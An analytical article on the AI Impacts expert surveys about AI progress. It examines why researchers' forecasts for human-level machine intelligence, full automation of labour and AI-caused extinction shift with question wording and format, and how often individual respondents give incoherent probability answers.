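The order of the questions is a better candidate explanation for the gap. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the HLMI group was asked about HLMI first, without seeing examples of hard tasks or having to think of the hardest one. The FAOL group had just estimated when machines could do four occupations and then thought of the hardest job they could, and FAOL can't arrive before machines can do that job. In 2016 AI Impacts summarized the result as an effect of "asking people about specific jobs", a more confident explanation than Grace and colleagues offer in the later study.

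Asking respondents to name the last occupation can't fully explain the difference between the groups, though. They forecast when the job of AI researcher would be automated before the survey asked that question, and their date for that one job was already later than the other group's date for all tasks. Either listing particular jobs or using the word "occupation" had an effect.

Grace and colleagues drew the two possible misreadings from their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may think of automating occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. That would help to explain the late date for surgeons, but it does little to explain the late date for AI researchers, who mostly work at computers. The write-in answers also count against it, because few of the jobs in the four most common categories are mainly manual. In 2023 respondents most often named computer and mathematical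 jobs as the last to be automated (91 answers), followed by jobs in the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49).

Alternatively, respondents may take FAOL to require that employers actually replace their workers. Both definitions include an instruction to think about feasibility, and the 2016 questionnaire repeats it when asking for the last occupation. But one fixed-years question asks how likely it is that HLMI "exists", while the other asks how likely it is that full automation of labor "will happen". If this reading explained the whole gap, the typical respondent would have to expect about 50 years in which machines could do every job better and more cheaply while employers kept hiring people.

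### What a new experiment could separate

Published results can't separate these causes because the differences always occur together. Everyone who forecast HLMI saw the instruction about science but no list of occupations, while everyone who forecast FAOL saw the list but not the instruction. A survey could separate the causes by randomizing each difference separately.

| Possible cause | What to vary at random |
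|---|---|
| Instruction to assume undisrupted science | Show it before both questions, or before neither |
| Occupations asked about first | Ask about the same occupations before both questions, or before neither |
| Physical work counted only for occupations | Add a sentence to both definitions that physical work counts, or leave it out |
| Feasibility confused with adoption | Ask when each milestone will be "feasible", or keep the present verbs |
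| The words "task" and "occupation" | Nothing further, since this is the gap that remains when all else is equal |

Four variations, each with two settings, make 16 versions of the questionnaire for each milestone, or 32 in all. If the 2,488 people who forecast one of the milestones in 2023 had been split evenly among them, each version would have had only about 78 answers. But to measure the effect of the instruction, an analyst would compare the HLMI–FAOL gap in the half of the sample that saw it with the gap in the half that did not, rather than compare single versions.

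The first two variations would give clear answers, because an instruction or a list of occupations is either present or absent. The effect of a clarifying sentence would be harder to interpret. If adding a sentence about physical work moved the HLMI date later, some respondents must have been leaving physical work out, but if the date didn't move, they may have been counting it all along or may have skipped the sentence. The 2016 survey collected some direct evidence on interpretation by offering a random tenth of each group, about ten people in the FAOL group, an optional box for comments on how they had understood the question.

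Even a perfect experiment of this kind would compare different people. It could show, for example, that the word "occupation" adds 30 years to forecasts, but not whether a given researcher thinks the two milestones should share a date. Learning that requires showing the researcher both definitions and asking, as Frisch did.

### How many researchers would date HLMI first

The full distribution of answers shows much more about individual respondents than the two headline dates do. Adamczewski published three points from each distribution for 2023.

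| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years until a 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Years until a 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
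| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds turn these into a minimum share of people. In the row for a 50% chance of HLMI, the 85th percentile is 50 years, so at least 85% of that group expected even odds within 50 years. The median for FAOL is 70 years, so at least half of the other group expected even odds more than 50 years away. Since 85% and 50% add up to 135%, at least 35% of researchers would have given both answers if asked each question separately.

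The fixed-years format gives the same figure with different respondents. At least 85% gave HLMI a chance of 4% or more within 20 years, and at least half gave FAOL 2% or less. So at least 35% would have rated HLMI as more probable than FAOL within 20 years.

The two results match because both compare an 85th or 15th percentile with a median, which always gives 35%. The real minimum is probably higher, and an analyst could find it by checking every threshold in the public anonymized answers. Some rows also can't be used with only three percentiles. In the 90% rows, for example, the 85th percentile for HLMI and the median for FAOL are both 100 years. An unknown number of people may have answered exactly 100 years to both, and those people would not be putting HLMI first.

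The averages provide a check that does not depend on percentiles. The average probability was 54.6% for HLMI within 40 years and 24.7% for FAOL within 50 years. Since one person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points, the 29.9-point gap means that at least 29.9% of researchers would have given HLMI the higher probability, even though its deadline was ten years shorter.

The table doesn't set a useful maximum on the share of respondents who put HLMI first. Every FAOL date in it is later than the matching HLMI date, so nearly everyone might have done so.

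The 35% minimum could be somewhat too high because of chance and missing answers. In the fixed-probabilities format, 875 people gave dates for HLMI and about 390 for FAOL, so the margin of error is 5 or 6 points. The question about AI researchers, which respondents skipped most often in 2023, is in the FAOL block, and about a tenth of those who saw it in this format left it blank. If a tenth of the FAOL group and 4% of the HLMI group had also skipped the milestone questions, the minimum would be 27% in the worst case.

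The more serious caveats concern whether the 35% are making a mistake. The bound compares the questions as the survey presented them, including differences in whether they came with the instruction about science and the list of occupations. The list might have made some researchers notice obstacles and date FAOL later. If they had then seen the HLMI question, they might have moved that date later too. Their separate answers would conflict only because they had thought harder before giving one of them. Others may not accept that doing every task means being able to do every job. So the result establishes that at least about a third of researchers would have dated HLMI before FAOL. They would be incoherent only if they also read the two definitions as AI Impacts does.

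### The same milestone in two formats

The second contradiction is harder to explain away, because both groups forecast the same event. In 2023, the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years among the 837 people asked in the fixed-years format, and after 17 years among the 875 asked in the fixed-probabilities format.

The pattern goes back to the first edition, and AI Impacts had also seen it in trials on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The 2016 medians can be compared directly at horizons where both formats give a probability. For instance, the median respondent given fixed probabilities gave 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while the median respondent given fixed years gave a 30% chance within 40 years.

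| Milestone and horizon, 2016 | Median, fixed probabilities | Median, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver, 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson, 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon, 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon, 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher, 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI, 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL, 50 years | 10% | 3% |

If all respondents gave coherent answers, the medians would agree across the formats and the two columns would match apart from chance. They match only in the first row. In every other row, the fixed-years format has the lower probability, which means a later forecast.

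Adamczewski uses retail salespeople to show the size of the effect in 2023. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, 2043 was the 85th percentile of the dates given for a 50% chance. The contrast is even stronger for 2073. The median probability for that year was 90% in the fixed-years format, while at least 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave an earlier date for a 90% chance.

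These figures show much less about individuals than the gap between HLMI and FAOL does, though they look as dramatic. Anyone who expects a 90% chance before 2073 should answer 90% or more when asked about 2073. At least 85% of one group expected that, and at least half of the other group answered 90% or more. The exact share in the second group is unknown and may be well above half, because 90% is a round number that many people may have typed. If the share was 85%, everyone could be coherent. The published percentiles for HLMI similarly show only that some people would have been inconsistent had they answered both questions. Nearly everyone might have been, since any difference between a person's two answers breaks the rule that equivalent questions get equal answers. Some of those differences would be trivial, such as answering "20 years" for a 50% chance in one format and 45% within 20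 years in the other.

A survey could count inconsistent researchers directly by asking a small random group about one milestone again near the end, in the other format. The first answer would probably influence the second, but the result would still show how many researchers fail to match their own curve when they have the chance.

It is also unclear why fixed years lead to later forecasts. One possibility is that the fixed-probabilities question presupposes that the milestone will arrive. Respondents must say when the chance will reach 90%, so a doubter has to write "never" or a very large number to object. In the fixed-years format, a doubter can enter 0%, as at least 15% of respondents did when asked about FAOL within 50 years. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation in the survey. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

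The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both formats, so the format does not cause it, but the two effects add up. From the 2023 survey, one could accurately report either that the median researcher expected even odds of machines outdoing people at every task within 20 years, or that the same median researcher gave machines a 10% chance of being able to outdo people at every job within 50 years.

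### How readers have used the gaps

Most writers choose the HLMI date. The six articles in Adamczewski's sample that gave only that date include work in philosophy, law, psychology and economics. Two are economics papers about existential risk, the danger that AI could end or permanently cripple human civilization, and a 69-year difference in the date could matter a great deal there. The one article that reported both dates is about malicious uses of AI.

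News coverage has tended to lead with the HLMI date. VentureBeat's headline reported a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years, though the story itself included both forecasts. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, a trade-press report on the journal version, also has only the HLMI date in its headline. The study's abstract gives both dates.

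One could reasonably prefer the HLMI figure because more than twice as many people answered that question in 2023, its date has moved less between editions, and its definition resembles what many people mean by artificial general intelligence. But a larger sample only makes the average answer more precise, and doesn't show that the question better measures what researchers believe. The FAOL group had thought about particular jobs before answering, and if that is why their dates were later, their forecast may be the more considered one.

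Grace and colleagues have a third way of estimating when AI will reach human level. They asked some researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each reported rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years in 2023, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This is weak support for the HLMI forecast because the calculation assumes a constant pace, while most respondents thought progress had sped up. It also concerns one subfield at a time, and nobody knows what share of subfields must reach human level before machines can do everything.

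Some critics draw the opposite lesson from the gap and dismiss both dates. They argue that if replacing "task" with "occupation" moves the forecast by most of a century, the respondents can't have had a settled forecast, and the figures mostly reflect how the team asked. Grace and colleagues accept much of this and add that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. They respond that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, that researchers know the technology and its history better than almost anyone, and that readers should use their forecasts alongside other evidence.

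The argument from averaging is the weakest part of that defense. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, as when some guess too early and others too late. But a question's wording shifts everyone's answers in roughly the same direction, and adding respondents doesn't remove that shift. The number of people who dated HLMI or FAOL nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, yet the two forecasts were still 69 years apart in 2023. Averaging across wordings would help only if their effects fell evenly on both sides of the truth, which nobody has shown.

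The critics' conclusion also goes too far because people making up numbers on the spot, with no underlying view, would be unlikely to react alike to new developments, yet the answers to both questions moved in the same direction between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the two years using only answers in the fixed-probabilities format, excluding the most extreme ones. The 50% date for HLMI was about 12 years closer in 2023 (95% confidence interval 8 to 17), and the 50% date for FAOL was about 38 years closer (13 to 62). For HLMI, even the format that gave the later date in 2023 put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022. Comparing answers to identically worded questions across years avoids most of the trouble with wording. It can show that researchers came to expect these milestones sooner, but not whether 2047 or 2116 was closer to what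 they believed.

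## Extinction probabilities compared between groups and within respondents

Researchers can dispute whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event, but they have less room to dispute how the extinction questions relate, because those questions share nearly all of their words. In the general version the cause is future AI advances, and in the narrower version it is human inability to control AI. In 2023 the survey team added a version that gives the general question a 100-year limit.

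| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Year | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% |

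(The figures come from Grace and colleagues. Standard deviations are in percentage points.)

The narrower question had a higher mean and median answer in both years. Coherent people would give the narrower question a probability no higher than the broader one, so its median would be no higher either. A group of such people could produce this pattern only by chance in who received which question.

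### Whether chance explains the gap

In 2022, it was reasonable to guess that the medians differed by chance. When AI Impacts first published the results, Katja Grace pointed out that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. In 2023, 340 of the 661 people asked about loss of control (51.4%) gave 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. A doubling of the median can therefore depend on a few people's answers, so the means are a better test.

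For the two years, the standard errors and the gaps between the means are:

- 2022: √(22.1²/149 + 26.2²/162) ≈ 2.74 points. The gap was 20.5 − 15.7 = 4.8 points, or about 1.75 standard errors.
- 2023: √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.19 points. The gap was 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors.

If the two wordings made no difference, answers to the narrower question would be this much higher by chance about one time in 25 with the 2022 groups and about one time in 270 with the 2023 groups. If researchers were coherent, these odds would be the same or lower, because the true gap would be zero or in the other direction.

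The larger sample in 2023 cut the standard error by more than half. If there were no real difference between the groups, the 2023 gap should have been within about 2.3 points of zero 95% of the time, but it was 3.2 points. AI Impacts had already reported the pattern before the 2023 survey, so nobody chose the comparison because it looked striking in the 2023 results. Weighting the two years by their precision gives a gap of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1.

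Skipping is unlikely to explain it either. The three versions drew 1,321, 661 and 655 answers in 2023, almost exactly two to one to one. That ratio would be odd if one wording had led many people to skip the question.

The gap is probably real but small, with a 95% confidence interval for 2023 of about 0.9 to 5.5 points. A 3.2-point gap between averages proves only that at least 3.2% of researchers would rate the narrower event higher if asked about each separately. The published figures don't give a useful upper limit on that share.

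The mean for the 100-year question is 1.8 percentage points below the mean with no time limit, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors. A lower mean is consistent with the rules of probability, but the difference is surprisingly small, since the 100-year mean is 89% of the mean with no time limit. Researchers could coherently think that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so within a century. The group answers would also look the same if researchers had paid little attention to the deadline.

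### Why the narrower event drew the higher figure

If chance is an unlikely explanation, something in the wording must have raised the answers. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the cause was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Tversky and Kahneman explained the conjunction fallacy the same way. Losing control of a powerful machine is a familiar story, whereas respondents asked about "AI advances" have to imagine one.

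A complaint from one participant fits this explanation. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that the survey encourages speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. The general wording does not name a mechanism, so someone who can't think of one will give a low probability, and might give a higher one after reading about loss of control.

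The effect is much weaker than among the Istanbul forecasters, whose average for the special case was more than three times their average for the general one. Here the ratio is 1.2, though the two studies averaged answers differently, so the comparison is rough. AI researchers in 2023 had read a great deal about loss of control, and many of them probably thought of it when they saw the general question.

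The other possibility is that some respondents did not see the second event as part of the first. A researcher who fears a war fought with AI weapons may blame governments rather than "AI advances", and so give the general question a low probability. She may still count that war when asked about human inability to control AI systems, because governments failed to control what they built. On her reading, the "narrower" question is the broader one, and her answers are coherent.

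Respondents may also read the narrower question as conditional, taking the inability to control AI as given and estimating only how likely extinction would then be. Someone who puts 20% on losing control and 50% on extinction if that happens should answer 10%, but would answer 50% under this misreading.

In 2023, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles was 19 points for the general question and 29 for the narrower one. Given the medians, the upper quartile must lie between 19% and 24% for the general question and between 29% and 39% for the narrower one. Much of the difference between the questions therefore comes from people who gave high answers. The conditional reading would produce this pattern, but a vivid story might too, if it mostly influenced people who were already worried. AI Impacts developed its questions by having test respondents talk aloud about what they thought the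 questions meant. Using the same method on these two wordings could show how respondents read them.

### Two answers from the same people

Nearly all respondents had already given a probability for the worst of HLMI's five possible long-run effects, "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", before they reached an extinction question. In 2023, 2,704 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about long-run effects and 2,637 answered an extinction question, so at least 2,563 answered both.

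Their mean answer for "extremely bad" was 9%. The mean over all three extinction groups was

(1,321 × 16.2% + 661 × 19.4% + 655 × 14.4%) / 2,637 ≈ 16.6%

The difference between two averages equals the average individual difference. For the separate groups, that individual difference could only be estimated, because nobody answered both questions. Here nearly everyone did, so respondents' answers rose by an average of about 7.6 points from one question to the other.

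The two sets of people are not quite identical. Up to 141 people may have answered only the HLMI question, and up to 74 only an extinction question. In the worst case, where all 141 typed 0% and all 74 typed 100%, the average change among the rest would still be about 4.6 points.

The rise from 9% also appears with every wording of the extinction question. The mean was 14.4% in the 100-year group, 16.2% in the general group and 19.4% in the group asked about loss of control.

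An average change doesn't show how many people changed their answers. The median answer to most of these questions was 5%, which suggests that many did not. But the published figures do set a minimum for the share of the loss-of-control group who did. At least a quarter of that group gave a probability of 29% or more to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, while only about one respondent in ten gave 25% or more to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. So at least 15% of the group, give or take 4 points, gave 29% or more to the first and less than 25% to the second.

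Anyone could calculate the exact number from the anonymized data, which contain both answers from each person. Neither Grace and colleagues nor AI Impacts appears to have published a table of these pairs.

### Whether the change is a contradiction

The average respondent gave human extinction from AI a 16.6% chance but gave an extremely bad outcome only 9%. At least three differences between the questions might make these answers coherent, or at least understandable.

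One is that the five-part question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and the extinction questions don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey and told Scientific American that not every researcher accepts this assumption, and that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. In this pair, though, the question with the assumption produced the lower estimate. Dropping the assumption would normally reduce that estimate further, because a researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive should see less danger if it might not.

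The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose a researcher gives exactly the two averages, and counts extinction and disempowerment as extremely bad. Let *h* be her probability that HLMI will ever exist, and *y* her probability that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in a world where HLMI never exists. Coherence requires

16.6% ≤ *h* × 9% + (1 − *h*) × *y*

If she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, *y* must be at least 24%. If she thinks the chance is 90%, *y* must be at least 85%. In either case, she has to believe that weaker AI is far more dangerous than HLMI. This is conceivable, because an AI-designed virus could end civilization before anyone built HLMI, and HLMI would then never exist. But in the 90% case, more than half of her total risk would have to come from AI weaker than HLMI. Few people are likely to believe that, so the assumption about HLMI can explain some individual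 pairs but can hardly explain the average.

The format may have had more influence. In the five-part question, respondents have to take every point they give to "extremely bad" from the other four outcomes. In an extinction question, they type one number and don't give probabilities for the alternatives. People who are unsure may drift toward an even split, which is 20% for one of five outcomes and 50% for a yes-or-no question. This would explain why the extinction answer is higher, but the two answers would still be incoherent, because extinction is only part of the "extremely bad" outcome.

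The remaining possible explanation is that the extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which need not count as "extremely bad". A researcher may imagine a future in which machines run everything and people live comfortably without power, and class it as "on balance bad" or even neutral. In 2023 the mean for "on balance bad" was 18%, so the two bad outcomes had a combined mean of 27%, well above the 16.6%. AI Impacts acknowledges in its FAQ that it isn't clear how much of the probability concerns literal extinction, and that the words "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

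The survey team added the extinction questions in 2022 because, in retrospect, it seemed unclear how bad "extremely bad" was. When the medians for the two outcomes were similar, the team took this as a sign that most "extremely bad" answers referred to extinction or something equally severe. The means fit this interpretation badly, because the average probability given for extinction is higher than the average for "extremely bad" outcomes, which should include extinction.

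Answers to the two questions also diverged between 2022 and 2023. The mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. The margin of error on the second change is nearly 4 points, so the true change could have been a small fall, but not one of 5 points. If both questions measured the same underlying worry, their means should have moved together.

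The order of the questions also complicates the comparison. Respondents see the extinction question near the end, after questions about other risks and AI safety research. Some also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. A respondent could have become more worried during the survey, so her two answers, given about 10 minutes apart, could differ because her view changed.

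A person-by-person table could separate these cases fairly well. An extinction answer above the "extremely bad" answer may only mean that the respondent classes disempowerment as less than extremely bad. An extinction answer above the respondent's total for both bad outcomes is much harder to defend, because the respondent would have to regard permanent disempowerment as neutral or good, or expect most of the danger to come from AI short of HLMI. The size of this second group would be the best available count of researchers whose extinction answers conflict.

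### The claim that the median view is at least 5%

AI Impacts argues that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similar, and that this finding holds across all three versions.

Inferring the general risk from answers about special cases works only if researchers follow the rule that a special case can't be more likely than the general one, and the loss-of-control answers are evidence that some don't. A person who gave 5% to extinction through loss of control might have given 2% to extinction from AI in general. The inference from the 100-year version is safer, since those answers show no sign of breaking the rule.

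The conclusion holds without the inference, because the 1,321 people who answered the general question were a random draw from the sample, and their median was 5%. The other two groups add little to this.

AI Impacts also considers a pessimistic case for missing answers, in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%, so at least 55% of those who answered an extinction question gave 5% or more. People who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as the whole sample, so the 5% median doesn't come from a committed minority.

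Across the four wordings, including "extremely bad", the medians were 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%, but the means ranged from 9% to 19.4%. The medians agree partly because 5% is a common answer.

Agreement between groups also doesn't show that the same individuals gave 5% both times. On the HLMI question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and at least 55% gave that much to extinction. These shares add up to at least 112.8%, so the published figures show only that at least about 13% of people gave 5% or more both times. The true share is probably much higher, since people who are pessimistic about one danger tend to be pessimistic about others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that participants in a forecasting tournament who gave higher estimates for AI risk also gave higher estimates for biological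 and nuclear risks.

So the claim is right if it means that most respondents will answer 5% or more whichever version they see, but it is less certain that most researchers hold a stable belief that the probability is that high.

### A format that changed answers almost a millionfold

Respondents also answer in percentages under all four wordings. If the percentage format itself raises the answers, comparing the wordings with one another can't reveal it.

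The same tournament provides evidence that it might. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe four months of discussion in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, did little to change each other's estimates. The team also surveyed the public. College graduates who answered in percentages gave estimates of a few percent. In another format, people first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million, which would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

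These medians come from separate groups, so they give little information about how many individuals would have changed their answers. The format and the examples also changed together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. Readers who commented on the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought that odds alone would produce the effect, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another expected the examples of rare events to matter more, and suggested listing the same kinds of events in percentages.

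Grace and colleagues treat the result as a warning that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers on some scale, though their expertise and training might reduce it. Grace gives a fuller reply in the FAQ, where she makes four points:

- Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels she should enter a whole number, would type 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how she would get to 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. It would be strange if those answers were also attempts to express tiny numbers, or if they were sincere and only the answers around 5% were not.
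- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and it isn't clear that the answers in the odds format are the more reliable ones.
- If thinking about rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI should give the lowest. In 2023 their median was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it.

The first two points are good replies to the idea that respondents know their number and enter it badly. They are weaker against the idea that respondents have no number until they see the question and take their sense of scale from the answer box, because the percentage format could then raise every answer, including the 10s and the 50s. The last point has a weakness that Grace and colleagues mention in the paper, which is that people may think more about the subject because they are worried. A single result doesn't establish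 which format is better, but nobody has shown that percentages are better either.

A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect and expected it to be smaller among the tournament's experts, most of whom already held considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another reader replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 instead of a million, 5% would still become 1 in 200,000.

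This would be easy to test on AI researchers. A survey could randomly assign four versions of the general extinction question, asking for percentages or odds, with or without a list of rare events. A tenfold effect, far smaller than the one among the public, would move a median of 5% to 0.5%, and groups of about 150 people, as in 2022, would be large enough to detect it. Asking each person again in the other format near the end of the survey would also show whether researchers stand by their first figure when they see the second scale.

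## Answers one researcher gave in a single sitting

The same ESPAI respondent could give contradictory answers in several places, including the extinction and long-run-effect questions. In 2023, respondents who forecast the timing of HLMI usually also did so for four of the 39 tasks, giving 15 numbers across five milestones. Those who received the FAOL block forecast the timing of ten milestones. The rules of probability connect many of these numbers, and an analyst can count the conflicts directly, without the bounds needed to compare separate groups.

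| Answers from one person in 2023 | People | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Three points for one milestone | 2,752 | A later date is never less probable than an earlier one |
| Five occupations and FAOL | 774 | FAOL comes no earlier than any of the five |
| HLMI and four tasks | up to 1,714 | HLMI comes no earlier than a task that human workers do |
| Chance of a development within 2 and within 30 years of HLMI | 580 | The 30-year chance is at least as high |
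| Any particular pair of the 39 tasks | about 20 | Depends on the pair |
| Five long-run effects of HLMI | 2,704 | The five total 100% |

The last row can't reveal any incoherence, because the questionnaire accepted only valid answers to that question.

### Probabilities that fall as time passes

A researcher who gives a milestone a 50% chance within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 20% within 50 is being incoherent, because the chance cannot fall as the period gets longer. The equivalent mistake in the fixed-probabilities format is to say that the chance will reach 50% in 30 years and 90% in 20. Grace and colleagues removed such answers as errors before fitting any curves. In their preprint, they reported that 196 participants, or 7% of the sample, gave at least one. In the journal version, they reported 206 participants, who gave 555 such answers out of 17,793 (3%). In the 2022 data, they removed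 92 of 5,218 answers, from 38 of 711 people.

Some of these respondents had apparently misread the question as asking them to divide 100% among the three dates. Such a person might answer 60/30/10 for something she expects soon and 10/30/60 for something distant. The second answer looks fine, so the team also removed answers that summed to 100% if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. This took out another 117 answers, from 67 people according to the journal version. (The preprint has 7 people.)

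Misreading also explains the clustering of these answers better than careless typing does. If each answer independently had a 3% chance of being out of order, about 500 people would have given at least one such answer, more than twice the actual number. Hardly anyone can believe that a milestone is less likely to have arrived by 2073 than by 2033. Most of the removed answers therefore probably came from people misunderstanding the form, and they are little evidence of whether those people's opinions on AI conflict.

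The 7% is still a minimum for the share of respondents who gave any incoherent answers. The filter only compares three answers about a single milestone, and that is about the easiest consistency rule in the survey to follow. Because it doesn't compare answers to different questions, it would miss a person who dated FAOL before the automation of surgery, or one who split 100% as 10/30/60 every time.

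The 7% figure covers only one kind of mistake and depends on how many milestones each person dated, so it is not an error rate for the whole survey. Neither count separates the two formats, and only the fixed-years format invites people to divide 100% across the years. If all 206 people who gave falling probabilities at least once were in that half of the sample, they made up about 15% of it.

Removing these answers makes the published forecasts look more coherent than the raw answers, though curve fitting and averaging would have hidden most of the problem anyway. A fitted gamma curve always rises over time, whatever the data. Averaging can also hide a minority of incoherent answers. If 93 people answer 10%, 30% and 50% and seven answer 60%, 30% and 10%, the means are 13.5%, 30% and 47.2%, which rise as they should. Removing the seven makes sense for a forecast, since nobody knows what they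 meant, but a smoothly rising curve is no evidence that respondents were consistent.

### Dating single jobs and then all jobs

The FAOL block is a more demanding test because the linked answers belong to different questions. AI Impacts' printout of the 2016 questionnaire shows the order of the questions, which the 2023 edition kept. A respondent first gives three points for each of the four listed occupations. She then names an existing occupation that she thinks will be "among the final ones" to become automatable, and gives three points for it. Last, she gives three points for FAOL, defined as the time "when all occupations are fully automatable".

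FAOL can't arrive before any single occupation is automatable. For every occupation *j* and every number of years *t*, a coherent respondent must therefore have

P(FAOL within *t* years) ≤ P(occupation *j* automatable within *t* years)

In the fixed-probabilities format, coherence requires a respondent to give at least as many years for FAOL as for each job at the same probability. With five jobs and three probabilities, each respondent supplies 15 comparisons. Here are two invented respondents.

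| Years until a 50% chance | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 15 | 15 |
| Surgeon | 30 | 30 |
| AI researcher | 40 | 40 |
| Named as among the last: psychotherapist | 60 | 60 |
| FAOL | 80 | 35 |

The second respondent gives machines a 50% chance of being able to do every job within 35 years, but the same chance of being able to do AI research within 40 years and psychotherapy within 60.

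The FAOL definition ends with the statement that machines "could be built" to do any job, and such machines may not exist yet. Someone who noticed only that phrase might give FAOL a slightly earlier date than a single job. But the preceding sentence requires all occupations to be fully automatable, in the sense she has just used for the individual jobs, so this reading doesn't fit the full definition.

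The first respondent puts FAOL 20 years after the automation of the job she named as among the last to be automated. This gap is coherent, and so would be one of 200 years. She was asked only for a job among the last, so another may be automated later. "All occupations" could also include jobs that nobody does yet, whereas the four listed jobs are "present-day occupations" and the one she names must already exist.

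Uncertainty can widen the gap further. Suppose she thinks ten jobs are about equally hard to automate and gives each a 50% chance of being automated within 60 years. If all ten are certain to be automated together, FAOL also has a 50% chance within 60 years. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are automated by then is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Any FAOL probability up to 50% is coherent, depending on how she thinks the jobs are connected. A very large gap is a reason to ask what she assumed, but it would be wrong to count it as a contradiction.

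Group results suggest that respondents treated the two questions as related. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved about 32 years closer for the named occupation (95% confidence interval 5 to 59) and, by the same method, about 38 years closer for FAOL.

Published percentiles limit how common violations can be for retail sales. According to Adamczewski, at least 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put an even chance of automating retail sales within 20 years, and at least 85% put an even chance of FAOL 20 or more years away. At least 70% must have done both, so no more than about 30% can have dated FAOL before retail sales at that probability. The true share is probably much lower. Violations are more likely for AI researcher and for the named occupation, whose dates are closer to those for FAOL.

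In 2016 the whole block was apparently on one page, since a single page timer covers it. Respondents could therefore look back at their dates for individual jobs while choosing one for FAOL, much as participants in the direct version of the Linda problem saw both statements. A low violation rate would show only that researchers follow the rule when they can see the relevant answers, not that their separate judgments agree.

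### Two years and thirty years after HLMI

About 880 respondents in 2023 also answered one of three questions about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of progress driven by AI itself. Two of the questions asked for a linked pair of probabilities, one for within two years of HLMI and one for within thirty. AI Impacts asked 298 people how likely technological progress is to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, and the median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. It asked another 282 how likely machines are to be vastly better than humans at all professions, and the medians were 10% and 60%.

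The thirty-year figure can't coherently be the lower one. Grace and colleagues report that nobody gave an invalid answer to these questions by mistake. If "invalid" includes a falling probability, as it does for the milestones, then none of the 580 people gave a lower thirty-year figure, though about 18 would have at the 3% rate for milestones. But for the extinction questions, the team removed only figures below 0 or above 100, and it may have done the same here.

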